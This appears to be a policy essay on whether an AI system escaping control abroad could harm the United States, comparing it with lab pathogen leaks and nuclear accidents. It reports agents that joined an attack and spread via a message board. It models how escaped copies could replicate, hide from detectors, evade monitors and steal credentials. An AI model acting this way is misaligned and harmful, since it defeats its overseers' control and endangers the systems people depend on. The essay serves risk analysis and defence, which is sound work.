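AI has made software flaws much easier to find, but someone still has to check each report and write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and then every user has to install it. If reports arrive faster than people can deal with them, unfixed flaws will accumulate, and an uncontrolled AI system with similar skills could find them too.

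Weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, are harder to repair because so many programs rely on the same few methods. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected methods or explain how they had found the weaknesses. Newer US standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses.

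The announcement matters for defence because defenders need cryptography to make repairs. Computers use digital signatures to check that a software update comes from its maker. A system that could forge those signatures could send out its own code as a security update. The companies have not said whether the weaknesses would allow such forgery. Three days before the announcement, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

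In some ways the defence worked well. The companies found the weaknesses, told the government promptly, and already had replacement standards to move to. They now plan to switch their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. The NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance lists several unapproved encryption methods to find and remove, including some widely used to secure websites.

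But Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect the attacks to improve, and that readiness now depends on the ability to change encryption methods quickly. That same week, Anthropic said its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on quantum-resistant standards meant to replace current encryption, although independent cryptographers said it was impractical.

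Secrecy about the methods should slow down criminals and foreign governments. It offers less protection against a loss of control, because an unreleased model that found a weakness once could probably find it again after escaping.

### Keeping essential services running

A 2015 amendment to the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order power companies to take emergency measures if the president declares a grid security emergency. The RAND players also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, because they expected the agents to have damaged the originals too badly to restore easily. In one session, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks too, so officials would need another way to communicate.

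Most publicly known cyberattacks have not had strategic effects. Sulmeyer's *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) argues that the main limit was a shortage of human experts. AI eases that shortage, so the American grid's survival so far is only limited evidence that it would withstand future attacks.

The public could lose confidence before the power goes out. Players in two of the RAND sessions worried about panic, and they disagreed about whether the government should encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines. The encryption announcements caused a mild version of this alarm. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was, and cryptocurrencies plunged. One American official felt it necessary to say that "people don't need to hoard food", although nothing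 had stopped working that week.

### Will the defenders have the stronger AI?

The best argument against the defence premise is that an uncontrolled system would have far less computing power than its opponents. Vermeer points out that it would have to find computing power on other people's machines, while defenders could devote whole data centres to fighting it. The United States has roughly 12 million H100-equivalents of AI compute. If American companies set aside 1% of that to fight a system that had seized a thousand chips, they would have about 120 times as much compute as the system. They also have the strongest models, and the large cloud companies can refuse to serve accounts they suspect.

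Defenders can also use their AI before an attack. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than a hundred other companies published an open letter saying that AI was already helping to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. They called the time available the "defenders' window", as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports. Better security would be useful even if nobody ever lost control of an AI system. The forum essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues that defences able to stop a hostile superintelligence would also stop a state or criminal directing one.

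Much of this advantage is hard to use. A defender's AI needs permission to enter a small water company's network, while an attacker's doesn't. With extra computing power, a defender can find a flaw in minutes but cannot make the company install the fix. Even Hugging Face, a technology company, had trouble getting help from the best American models, because their safety filters could not distinguish studying attack code from carrying out an attack. Developers can solve the filter problem by giving trusted defenders special access before an emergency.

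The hardest escape to defend against would be that of a developer's newest model. The only equally capable AI might be another copy of the same model, with the same training. After some of OpenAI's agents joined the attack in July and others refused, no developer could be sure that a copy would hunt down the escaped one.

### What defence could handle, and for how long

An agent attacking from its developer's servers is the easiest kind to stop. American defences can probably keep most such incidents from becoming disasters today, though not prevent all damage. A small model copying itself among hijacked computers would be harder to eliminate. Defenders might never find every copy, but with stronger models and far more compute they could probably limit the harm to the level of ordinary cybercrime.

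It is unclear whether the United States could defend itself against a frontier model that got its own weights out and started copies in several countries. The copies would need clusters of AI chips, whose owners could switch them off. Defence could succeed if the owners noticed and foreign governments helped, but it would fail if enough copies reached hidden or poorly monitored clusters. Nobody has shown a defence that would work against a superintelligence of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

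The time defenders have to prepare depends partly on where the system comes from. If Chinese models are four to nine months behind American ones, Americans have about that long to use their own best models to find the flaws that a Chinese system could later exploit. If an unreleased American model escapes, defenders may have no such lead, and everyone outside the company that built it could face an AI stronger than their own.

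The signatories of the August letter thought organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). A large cloud company can do a great deal in that time, but a county hospital that needs a new budget to replace its old equipment probably can't.

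## The comparison with pandemics

Supporters of the argument sometimes compare a loss of AI control to a pandemic. Americans learned from COVID-19 that something that starts in a distant city can kill people everywhere, and that borders do little to stop it. Supporters reason that if a laboratory accident can start a pandemic, an accident at an AI laboratory could do similar harm.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement urging the world to give the danger of human extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and scientists who study pandemics among the signatories. The Decoder's *Existential risk* notes that leading AI scientists from China also signed. The signatories agreed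 only that the risks deserve similar priority, not that an AI system would spread like a disease.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, extended the comparison after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that September. Commentators were judging the summit against the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Yang thinks that precedent fits only part of the problem, because nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, are kept in known places and are controlled through chains of command, while most AI risk lacks these features. For example, Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in February to a majority in September. Customers choosing a product is very different from infection, but the spread of these models does create more places where an accident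 could start.

The comparison seems less common in China. The Chinese warnings that Thorbecke discusses concern untrustworthy agents and AI that speeds up its own progress.

### What happened when pathogens escaped

Laboratories lose control of pathogens fairly regularly. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) counts 70 reported leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the wider community and 29 killed someone. Most of the causes are mundane. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a study of 309 laboratory infections and escapes from 2000 to 2021, 69.3% of which involved procedural errors by staff.

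SARS, a severe lung disease, is the best-documented case of a laboratory escape that people stopped. The epidemic of 2002–03 caused more than 8,000 cases and 774 deaths across 29 countries, according to *Laboratory Diagnosis of Four Recent Sporadic Cases of Community-acquired SARS*. After it ended, the virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing.

A 26-year-old graduate student in Beijing fell ill with SARS in late March 2004 after two weeks at the National Institute of Virology. She had never worked with the live virus. She travelled home by train while ill and infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected five other people. A researcher at the institute caught the virus separately. Chinese officials traced contacts and quarantined hundreds of people, and the outbreak stopped at nine known cases. CIDRAP News' *WHO says SARS outbreak is contained, but cause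 still unclear* (2004) reports that the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, praised China for acting swiftly once it had recognised and reported the outbreak.

In May 1977, an H1N1 influenza strain appeared in north-eastern China. Nobody stopped it, and it soon spread to the Soviet Union and then the rest of the world. H1N1 had died out in humans in 1957, yet the new virus was almost identical to samples from 1950. Flu viruses in circulation mutate constantly, so this one had probably been stored in a freezer in between. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* gives a laboratory accident or an escape from a live-vaccine trial as the most likely explanation.

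Dhawan and colleagues point to features of the virus that suggest it came from vaccine research. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* reports that experts at a WHO meeting in April 1976 had urged extreme caution over live vaccines made from another H1N1 strain. Chinese and Soviet virologists denied at the time that there had been an accident, and nobody has identified the laboratory. The strain was mild, and estimates of its death toll vary widely.

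COVID-19 is the precedent Americans remember. By the official count, it has killed about 1.2 million people in the United States. Its origin is still disputed. WHO's advisory group on new pathogens considers a jump from animals the best-supported explanation, but it cannot exclude a laboratory accident because it never received all the information it requested. Wuhan, where doctors found the first known cluster, has two major coronavirus research facilities. Investigators have not definitively identified an animal that passed the virus to people.

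The dispute over the pandemic's origin only partly affects the AI argument. However it started, the pandemic reached the United States and overwhelmed American defences. But advocates who cite it as proof that one laboratory's mistake killed a million Americans are assuming the answer to an open question.

Serious laboratory accidents can also stay local, as two further cases from Dhawan and colleagues show.

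| Escape | Does it pass easily between people? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1977 (probable escape) | Yes | Spread worldwide |
| Anthrax, Sverdlovsk, Soviet Union, 1979 | No | Officially 96 cases and 66 deaths, most of them people who lived or worked within 4 km |
| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Yes, but contact tracing can stop it | One death, no spread abroad |
| Brucella bacteria, Lanzhou, China, 2019 | Hardly ever | 10,528 infections, no reported deaths |

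The anthrax came from a weapons plant and was far deadlier than the 1977 flu, but it did not spread beyond the area downwind. The danger to people in other countries depended mainly on whether each case caused more cases.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure this with the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of people whom one case infects. An outbreak that starts with one case and has a constant *R* produces *R*^*n* new cases in the *n*th generation. At *R* = 3 the tenth generation contains 3^10, or about 59,000, new cases. At *R* = 0.8 each generation is on average smaller than the last, and the expected size of the whole outbreak is

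1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 cases

If *R* is above 1, an outbreak can keep growing until it runs short of people to infect, but below 1 it dies out. Health officials therefore don't have to prevent every infection. If *R* is 3, preventing a little over two-thirds of infections is enough.

For an uncontrolled AI system, *R* would be the number of lasting copies that each copy establishes before somebody shuts it off. Suppose each copy sets up a new one every five days. If a typical copy runs for fifteen days before its host notices it and shuts it off, *R* is 3. If hosts do this within four days, *R* is 0.8. The system is equally skilled in both cases, and the only difference is how quickly people notice it.

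Researchers have begun to build such models. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines *R* as the number of times a misbehaving agent hands work to other agents before someone stops it, multiplied by the chance that each handover makes the recipient misbehave too. In this model, harmful text spreads between agents, so an outbreak could run through one company's agents without any of them copying its own weights.

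The average can also hide wide variation between cases. In Beijing, the nurse infected five people and the student two, while the other known cases infected nobody. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations of an attack that passes between AI agents through the material they share. Among agents infected early enough to pass it on, 43% infected no others, and the top 20% caused 62% of the spread. Screening what the most widely read agents share could therefore prevent a disproportionate amount of the spread.

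### When larger groups spread better

AI agents could differ from viruses in an important way, because they can cooperate. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of *N* agents that makes one joint attempt per period to get more computers or accounts. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and success adds an average of *κ* new agents for each existing one. Over the same period, the population loses a fraction *μ* of its members, for instance because people shut them down. The expected change per period is

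*N* × (*κ* × *p*(*N*) − *μ*)

The population grows when *κ* × *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*, so the ratio *κ* × *p*(*N*) / *μ* plays the part of *R*.

If the agents work separately, the population grows only if each agent is skilled enough on its own, however many there are. If they pool their discoveries, larger groups succeed more often. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's illustrations, the agents need a 20% success rate to keep up with their losses. A group of 16 manages only 10%, so its *R* is 0.5 and it dies out. With a modest benefit from cooperation, *R* passes 1 at about 463 agents, even though no individual agent has improved. Ecologists call this kind of threshold a strong Allee effect.

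A developer could test a small group of agents, see that it cannot sustain itself, and then run a large group that might. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks cover at most 16. About 1,200 agents used the message board during the Hugging Face incident.

The model leaves out two things that would slow the agents down. It assumes that computers never become scarce and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. If the chance of detection rises quickly enough with the group's size, the group may never reach the threshold. Crawley and Tanaka don't claim that today's agents are close to it.

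Nobody has measured *R* for an AI system on the real internet. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Palisade Research's paper on its self-replication tests, warns that agents which spread beyond their original servers would have "no single off switch". The tests measured whether models could copy themselves, but *R* also depends on how long a copy would last once the machine's owner wanted it gone, which the tests did not measure.

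### Where the comparison holds

The comparison is most convincing on the origin premise. A virus infects susceptible people regardless of their nationality or which government funded any laboratory it came from. The 1977 flu mostly affected people under about 20 on both sides of the Cold War, because older people had already been exposed to related strains. An uncontrolled AI system looking for computers would likewise target those with weak passwords, whatever country they were in.

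The comparison also gives fair support to the loss premise, at least on how accidents happen. At Sverdlovsk, workers removed a clogged filter and nobody replaced it before the machines ran again. The Lanzhou plant used expired disinfectant. In 2007 foot-and-mouth, a livestock disease, escaped from a research site at Pirbright in England through a drain that people there already knew was damaged. The outbreak cost about £200 million, and repairing the drain would surely have cost far less. Switching on OpenAI's existing monitors before July 2026 would likewise have cost far less than cleaning up Hugging Face's servers. In all these cases, prevention at the source, where the system is built and run, was the cheaper option.

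The Beijing outbreak also shows the value of early warning. Investigators later learned that two other students at the institute had caught SARS in February 2004 and gone to hospital. Dhawan and colleagues suggest that the institute may have withheld these cases, which a joint report by WHO and China did not mention. If the institute had raised the alarm in February, it might have found the fault before the woman who carried the virus home began work there. OpenAI had a similar chance to raise the alarm in late May, when some of its staff first saw agents using a message board.

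### Where it fails

A virus carries its own instructions and uses the cells of anyone it infects, whereas a large AI system needs scarce chips. The 59,000 people in the tenth generation of an outbreak are less than 0.001% of humanity. Running 59,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model, at 13 chips each, would take about 770,000 chips, or more than 4% of the world's AI compute. The owners of those chips would probably notice long before then. They could also shut the chips down, which has no equivalent for an infected person. Small models avoid this limit but are less capable.

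The comparison can also make AI look too safe. A virus changes through random mutation and selection and can't find out what health officials are planning, whereas a capable AI system might read the published advice on how to detect it and change its behaviour the same day. COVID-19 spread partly because many carriers happened to have no symptoms, but an AI system could deliberately stay quiet until it had enough copies to survive being noticed. It might even do great harm with *R* at zero, since one copy in one data centre can attack computers all over the world.

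The pandemic comparison cannot settle whether the reach and defence premises are true. COVID-19 showed that a rich country with good hospitals can fail to protect itself from something that started abroad, but the virus spread through people who had to eat, work and care for one another. Defenders against an AI system could switch off the computers it runs on, though their decisions would be harder in some respects, such as whether to switch off a data centre that hospitals depend on.

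### Shared danger does not guarantee candour

The common threat of disease has not been enough to make governments honest. WHO's *International health regulations* page describes the rules as a legal framework for health emergencies that could cross borders. Since 2007 they have required governments to assess an urgent event within 48 hours and to notify WHO within 24 hours of finding that it may be an international emergency. Governments have no comparable duty to one another for AI accidents.

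The worst concealment came before these rules. Soviet officials blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later. But the newer duty has not produced prompt reports either. In December 2019, WHO's office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a notice on the city health commission's website.

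The latest test came in Siberia, where an employee of the Irkutsk Antiplague Research Institute was hospitalised with severe pneumonia on 29 September 2026 and died on 2 October. According to WHO's *Pneumonia of undetermined etiology* (2026), WHO learned of the death from media reports that suggested the employee had caught plague at work. Russia confirmed the death when WHO asked, but said there had been no plague and no laboratory accident. Patnaik reported in *Suspected Cases of Pneumonia in Russia* (2026) that Russia had quarantined about 200 contacts.

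Russia may well be telling the truth. ABC News' *Mystery surrounds young worker's death at Russia lab studying severe diseases* (2026) reports Russia's statement that more than 5,500 tests found no dangerous pathogen, and the rumour of a second case came from two tabloids. But Russia had not given WHO a confirmed diagnosis for the dead worker, so outsiders could not check its account. Chernova, Ullah and colleagues (2026) reported in *Russia says no epidemic risk as WHO pushes for transparency* that the American government joined WHO in pressing Moscow for openness.

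By then, the United States had left WHO. Its withdrawal, covered in Swissinfo's *US withdrawal from WHO puts global health in jeopardy*, took effect in January 2026. President Trump's order had accused the organisation of mishandling COVID-19 and giving in to political pressure from member states. *US Proposal To Eliminate PAHO Funding Raises Alarm Over Health Security* (Samantaroy, 2026) describes a further proposal to stop funding the Pan American Health Organization, which does similar work in the Americas.

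The United States also blocked a UN declaration on pandemic preparedness, according to the strongly partisan World Socialist Web Site's *United States blocks UN pandemic preparedness declaration* (2026). The director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, Erica Schwartz, cited "divisive ideologies" and an unresolved dispute over pathogen sharing and drug patents, which has also stalled WHO's Pandemic Agreement. The United States, which lost 1.2 million people to a virus from abroad, thus has a smaller role in the system that would warn it of the next one.

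Governments have reasons to keep an outbreak quiet even when the danger is shared. Reporting it can bring travel bans, lost trade and blame, while a government that stays silent may face no consequences if the outbreak dies out. Dhawan and colleagues note that the health regulations carry no tangible penalties. By contrast, countries must report certain animal diseases within 24 hours of confirming them, and a late report can lead to trade bans and fines. Dhawan and colleagues see this stricter enforcement as one reason misinformation stayed limited in the Pirbright outbreak.

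The new arrangement between Washington and Beijing on AI incidents is weaker than either system. Yang describes it as little more than an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical experts.

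## The comparison with nuclear accidents

Speakers at the House Select Committee on the CCP's June 2025 hearing repeatedly brought up nuclear technology, but they had different dangers in mind. Ritchie Torres and Zach Nunn compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, asked how the United States had kept nuclear technology from its rivals. Mark Beall was thinking of nuclear power stations. Jack Clark called AI "a proliferation problem", according to the committee's transcript. Part of his reason was that AI systems can do things their makers never intended, but that is a worry about accidents, regardless of who has the technology.

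These remarks conflate a reactor accident, an accidental or unauthorised launch, and the spread of weapons to more countries. The first two resemble a loss of AI control because people lose control of something dangerous. When another country builds a bomb, its government controls it, and the danger is what that government may decide to do. The spread of weapons is more like the theft of a model or the publication of its weights.

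The comparison with nuclear accidents makes AI look easier to contain than it is, because AI models, unlike enriched uranium, can be downloaded. Thomas Mahnken told the committee that export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons because they covered a well-defined set of technologies and few people had the know-how. The political scientist Graham Allison recalls in *The National Insecurity of AI* that John F. Kennedy expected 25 to 30 nuclear-armed states by the 1970s. Today there are nine. A bipartisan task force warned in the Belfer Center's *Report of the Task Force on Nuclear Proliferation and U.S. National Security* (2025) that the risk of proliferation is rising again while the tools to manage it weaken.

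### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Early on 26 April 1986, operators at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test on one of its four reactors to see whether the turbine, as it slowed down, could power the cooling pumps until the emergency generators started. They had disabled several safety systems and let the reactor become unstable at low power. When they tried to shut it down, the control rods' graphite tips briefly sped up the reaction. The reactor exploded, and its core burned for about ten days. The reactor had no containment structure, the strong airtight building that encloses most Western reactors.

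Engineers had seen the control rods do this in 1983, at a similar plant in Lithuania. The designers knew about the fault but did not fix it in time or make sure that operators understood it.

Soviet officials at first told the public nothing. They waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, the town of nearly 50,000 people beside the Chernobyl plant. On the morning of 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, some 1,100 kilometres away. Forsmark's managers suspected a leak at their own plant until other Swedish stations also reported high readings. The mix of radioactive substances suggested a reactor accident, and the wind had come from the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats asked, Soviet officials denied knowing of any accident. That evening, Soviet television broadcast a statement a few sentences long. Mikhail Gorbachev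 did not address the country about the accident until 14 May.

The delay mattered because one of the main dangers was brief and partly avoidable. Radioactive iodine collects in the thyroid, especially in children who drink contaminated milk, but ordinary iodine blocks it if taken early enough. Polish scientists detected the fallout with their own instruments on 28 April, and Poland began handing out iodine the next day, eventually reaching more than ten million children. In the worst-affected parts of the Soviet Union, many children kept drinking the milk. Doctors later diagnosed thousands of thyroid cancers among people exposed as children, though most of the patients survived.

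Fallout from Chernobyl contaminated about 200,000 square kilometres of Europe, more than two-thirds of it in Belarus, Russia and Ukraine. Britain restricted the sale of sheep from some Welsh hills until 2012. In the United States, monitors found traces in air, rain and milk in early May 1986, far below the levels at which officials would have told people to protect themselves.

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami knocked out the cooling at the Fukushima power station on Japan's east coast, and three reactors melted down. According to *The past and future of nuclear regulation* in Physics Today, the contamination forced about 100,000 people to relocate long term. Contaminated seawater took years to cross the Pacific. Samples taken on the Oregon coast in early 2016 contained about 0.3 becquerels of caesium-134 per cubic metre, which means roughly one atom broke down every three seconds in each cubic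 metre of water. The American limit for drinking water is thousands of times higher.

The two worst reactor accidents in history did no measurable physical harm to people in the United States. If losing control of an AI system were like a meltdown, the claim that an accident anywhere endangers Americans would be false for nearly every accident abroad.

### Hostages of each other

The political and economic damage spread much further. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Italy closed its remaining plants. Germany, some 9,000 kilometres from Fukushima, decided within months of that accident to give up nuclear power, and shut its last reactors in 2023. But Blandford and May note in *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* that the worldwide trend towards more nuclear energy continued after Fukushima.

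American power companies had already learned that they could suffer for one another's mistakes. On 28 March 1979, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The containment held, and people nearby received on average about as much radiation as from a chest X-ray, but the accident caused a crisis of confidence that threatened the whole industry. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his book about the crisis *Hostages of Each Other*, referring to the companies' predicament. They faced a weakest-link problem, in which everyone is only as safe as the least careful party. A well-run company in Texas could lose its business because of a badly run plant in Ohio, since frightened voters and politicians would not distinguish between them.

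Within nine months, the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies, inspect and grade each plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but it reveals them to the heads of all the companies at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. Insurers also consider the grades when setting premiums. Rees, who drew on more than a hundred interviews, credits INPO with much of the industry's improvement.

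Peer pressure did not always work quickly. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), shut it down in 1987 after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the company's top executives left. INPO had more influence because the NRC had the power to close a plant.

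After Chernobyl, operators tried the same approach across borders. In May 1989, before the Cold War had ended, they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. American and Soviet engineers visited one another's plants, and operators in China joined too. But WANO cannot close a plant, and no worldwide regulator backs it. Fukushima's owner was a member, yet the plant's sea wall was still too low. WANO responded to the accident there by reviewing plants more often.

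AI companies have less reason to protect one another than nuclear power companies did. In 1979, most American power companies had a local monopoly, so one company's engineers could help a plant in another state without the company losing customers to it. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers, and each might gain if an accident embarrassed the other, unless the accident were bad enough to bring new rules for both.

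### Would an accident bring bad laws?

Beall expects this. He told the 2025 hearing that a laissez-faire approach to nuclear energy had potentially led to an accident, which caused a "massive regulatory overcorrection" and deprived the country of access to nuclear energy. He didn't name the accident but presumably meant Three Mile Island. He argued that sensible federal rules for AI now could prevent an overreaction later. Clark similarly predicted that an accident or misuse without a federal framework in place would bring "really, really extreme overregulation".

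The history is more complicated. The federal government had licensed civilian reactors since the 1950s, so the industry was already regulated. Companies had also begun cancelling reactor orders well before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The accident did bring more rules and stricter enforcement, as The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* recounts, though a Republican Congress tried to reverse some of this in the 1990s. The country still gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from nuclear plants.

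Regulators did not overcorrect everywhere, either. European regulators began to require filters on reactor vents after 1979, while American and Japanese regulators did not. At Fukushima, unfiltered gas from three reactors contaminated the land. The NRC's staff later recommended filters, at an estimated $15 million to $20 million per reactor, but the commissioners decided not to require them. Lyman (2009), a physicist who studies nuclear safety, was alarmed by how often serious near misses still occurred. In late 2001, for example, the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio delay a shutdown for inspection. In March 2002, workers found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure.

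Beall's warning does not depend on every detail of this history. A frightened legislature can write bad law quickly, even after an accident that hurts almost nobody, as at Three Mile Island. His argument should therefore appeal even to people who doubt that an uncontrolled AI system could do much physical harm. But it is about the damage a political reaction can do, and is not enough to establish that an accident in China would endanger Americans.

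### The duty to warn the neighbours

Governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after Chernobyl, and it took effect a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency counts 136 parties to the convention, four of them international organisations. The United States, China and Russia are all parties.

The Convention applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the material has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could affect safety in another country. A government's duties extend to private companies under its control. The government must immediately tell the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), what happened, when and where. It must then promptly supply the information that others need to protect themselves, such as the likely cause, the amount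 released, the weather and the measures it is taking. Governments don't have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five main nuclear powers promised to do so voluntarily.

Compliance has been mixed. Japan contacted the IAEA on the day of the Fukushima accident. A few weeks later, the plant's operator released thousands of tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea, and South Korea complained that it had received no warning. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for reprocessing nuclear fuel. Russia denied that there had been an accident, and no government has reported one.

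The Convention has no penalties, and a government that may want to hide a release is the first to judge whether it matters to other countries. The ruthenium did no known harm abroad, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to report even if the plant was the source. Other countries still knew there had been a release because a network of detectors picked up the radioactive material. The new US-China channel for AI incidents has no comparable network. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign company also leaves traces, but, as at Hugging Face, they may not show who is responsible.

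### Locks on the other side's warheads

An accidental missile launch is a much closer parallel to a loss of AI control, because distance offers almost no protection. A missile from the Soviet Union could reach the United States in about half an hour, and the Americans had no dependable way to shoot it down. It would have been just as deadly whether the Soviet leadership had ordered the launch or a rogue officer had arranged it.

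In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting some of its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from setting off a warhead without authorisation. Allison explains why the United States wanted the Soviet Union to have something equivalent. Each side would have preferred the other to have no nuclear weapons, but once both had them, each gained if the other's government kept firm control over the decision to launch, so American help in securing Soviet warheads would also have protected American cities.

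The United States was more willing to share the idea of nuclear safeguards than the hardware. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described American precautions against accidental and unauthorised use, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would take similar ones. In 1971 the two countries signed an agreement to keep improving their own safeguards and to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion.

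Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, treats such exchanges as evidence that even Cold War enemies could cooperate on nuclear safety and security. The cooperation was limited because detailed designs for a lock could reveal how the weapon worked, and the recipient might suspect that the lock contained a hidden way to disable its arsenal. In the 1990s, American officials decided against sharing lock technology with China, partly because they feared revealing too much about their own weapons.

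Help became far more practical when the Soviet Union collapsed. In December 1991, Congress approved up to $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, under a programme named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The United States paid for safer containers and railway cars for warheads, and later for fences, sensors and accounting systems where nuclear material was stored. In 1994, an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan, enough for about two dozen bombs. The main fear by then was theft, so this work is a closer precedent for protecting model weights than for controlling an AI agent. It still shows that Americans would pay to prevent a danger at its source, in a country that had recently been their chief enemy.

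The most dangerous known nuclear incidents began with faulty or misread warnings. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews, which shows that a channel between governments is of little use if the foreign ministry doesn't pass warnings on to the people watching for missiles.

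The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), based on workshops with more than 300 participants, describes worst cases for AI and nuclear technology that mostly involve misuse, such as people using AI to plan an attack with a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material. Officers could also misread a warning if AI in a warning system produced an error that looked authoritative and left them less time to question it. A badly understood AI tool could be enough to start a nuclear war even if it obeyed its operators and never escaped.

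With an uncontrolled AI system, governments might also have nobody to deter or bargain with, as the Federation of American Scientists points out. Moscow could at least tell Washington about an accidental missile launch and keep its other missiles in their silos, but a Chinese leader might sincerely promise to stop an escaped AI's attack and be unable to do it.

### How well the four premises fit

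Reactors give strong support to the loss premise, and they allow a calculation that nobody can yet do for AI. The world's commercial reactors have operated for a combined total of roughly 20,000 years. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one accident each, that is about one major accident per 6,700 years of operation. With around 440 reactors running, the chance of at least one such accident somewhere in a given year is

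1 − (1 − 1/6,700)^440 ≈ 6%

This estimate averages over the industry's whole history, so it probably overstates the danger from newer and better-run reactors. It also assumes that reactors fail independently, but a single tsunami disabled three at Fukushima. Even so, a rough estimate based on three real accidents is better than a guess. For AI, there are few serious incidents to count, and the models change so quickly that last year's failures may be little help in predicting next year's.

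The reach premise, that an accident anywhere can harm the United States, applies poorly to reactors. A reactor can't move or copy itself, and what it releases becomes weaker as it spreads. The radioactive iodine from Chernobyl lost half its strength every eight days, so less than a thousandth was left after 80 days. A copy of an AI model is as capable as the original, wherever and whenever it is made. In the worst case, it might even improve itself.

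Reactor accidents are evidence against the premise that the country of origin doesn't matter. Three Mile Island had a containment building, which Chernobyl lacked, and this largely explains why the first accident hurt almost nobody nearby while the second forced whole towns to evacuate. Safety rules in the country of origin can therefore greatly affect how much harm an accident does. The comparison is weaker for AI because American and Chinese developers use more similar methods than American and Soviet reactor designers did, but good engineering could still make one country's systems much less likely to escape.

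Melted reactor fuel can be hard to cool, and a missile is nearly impossible to stop, but neither studies the people trying to stop it. An AI system might do so, and might also hide from them or steal their passwords. It might give them more time than a missile, which strikes once, but use that time to make their work harder.

Reactors are also easy to count. They are large, expensive and fixed in place, so a government can hardly build a power station in secret. In countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, IAEA inspectors count fuel, seal containers and install cameras to check that nobody diverts the fuel. But these inspections guard against bomb-making and would not have prevented Chernobyl. Each country is responsible for the safety of its own reactors, and international safety reviews depend largely on that country's consent.

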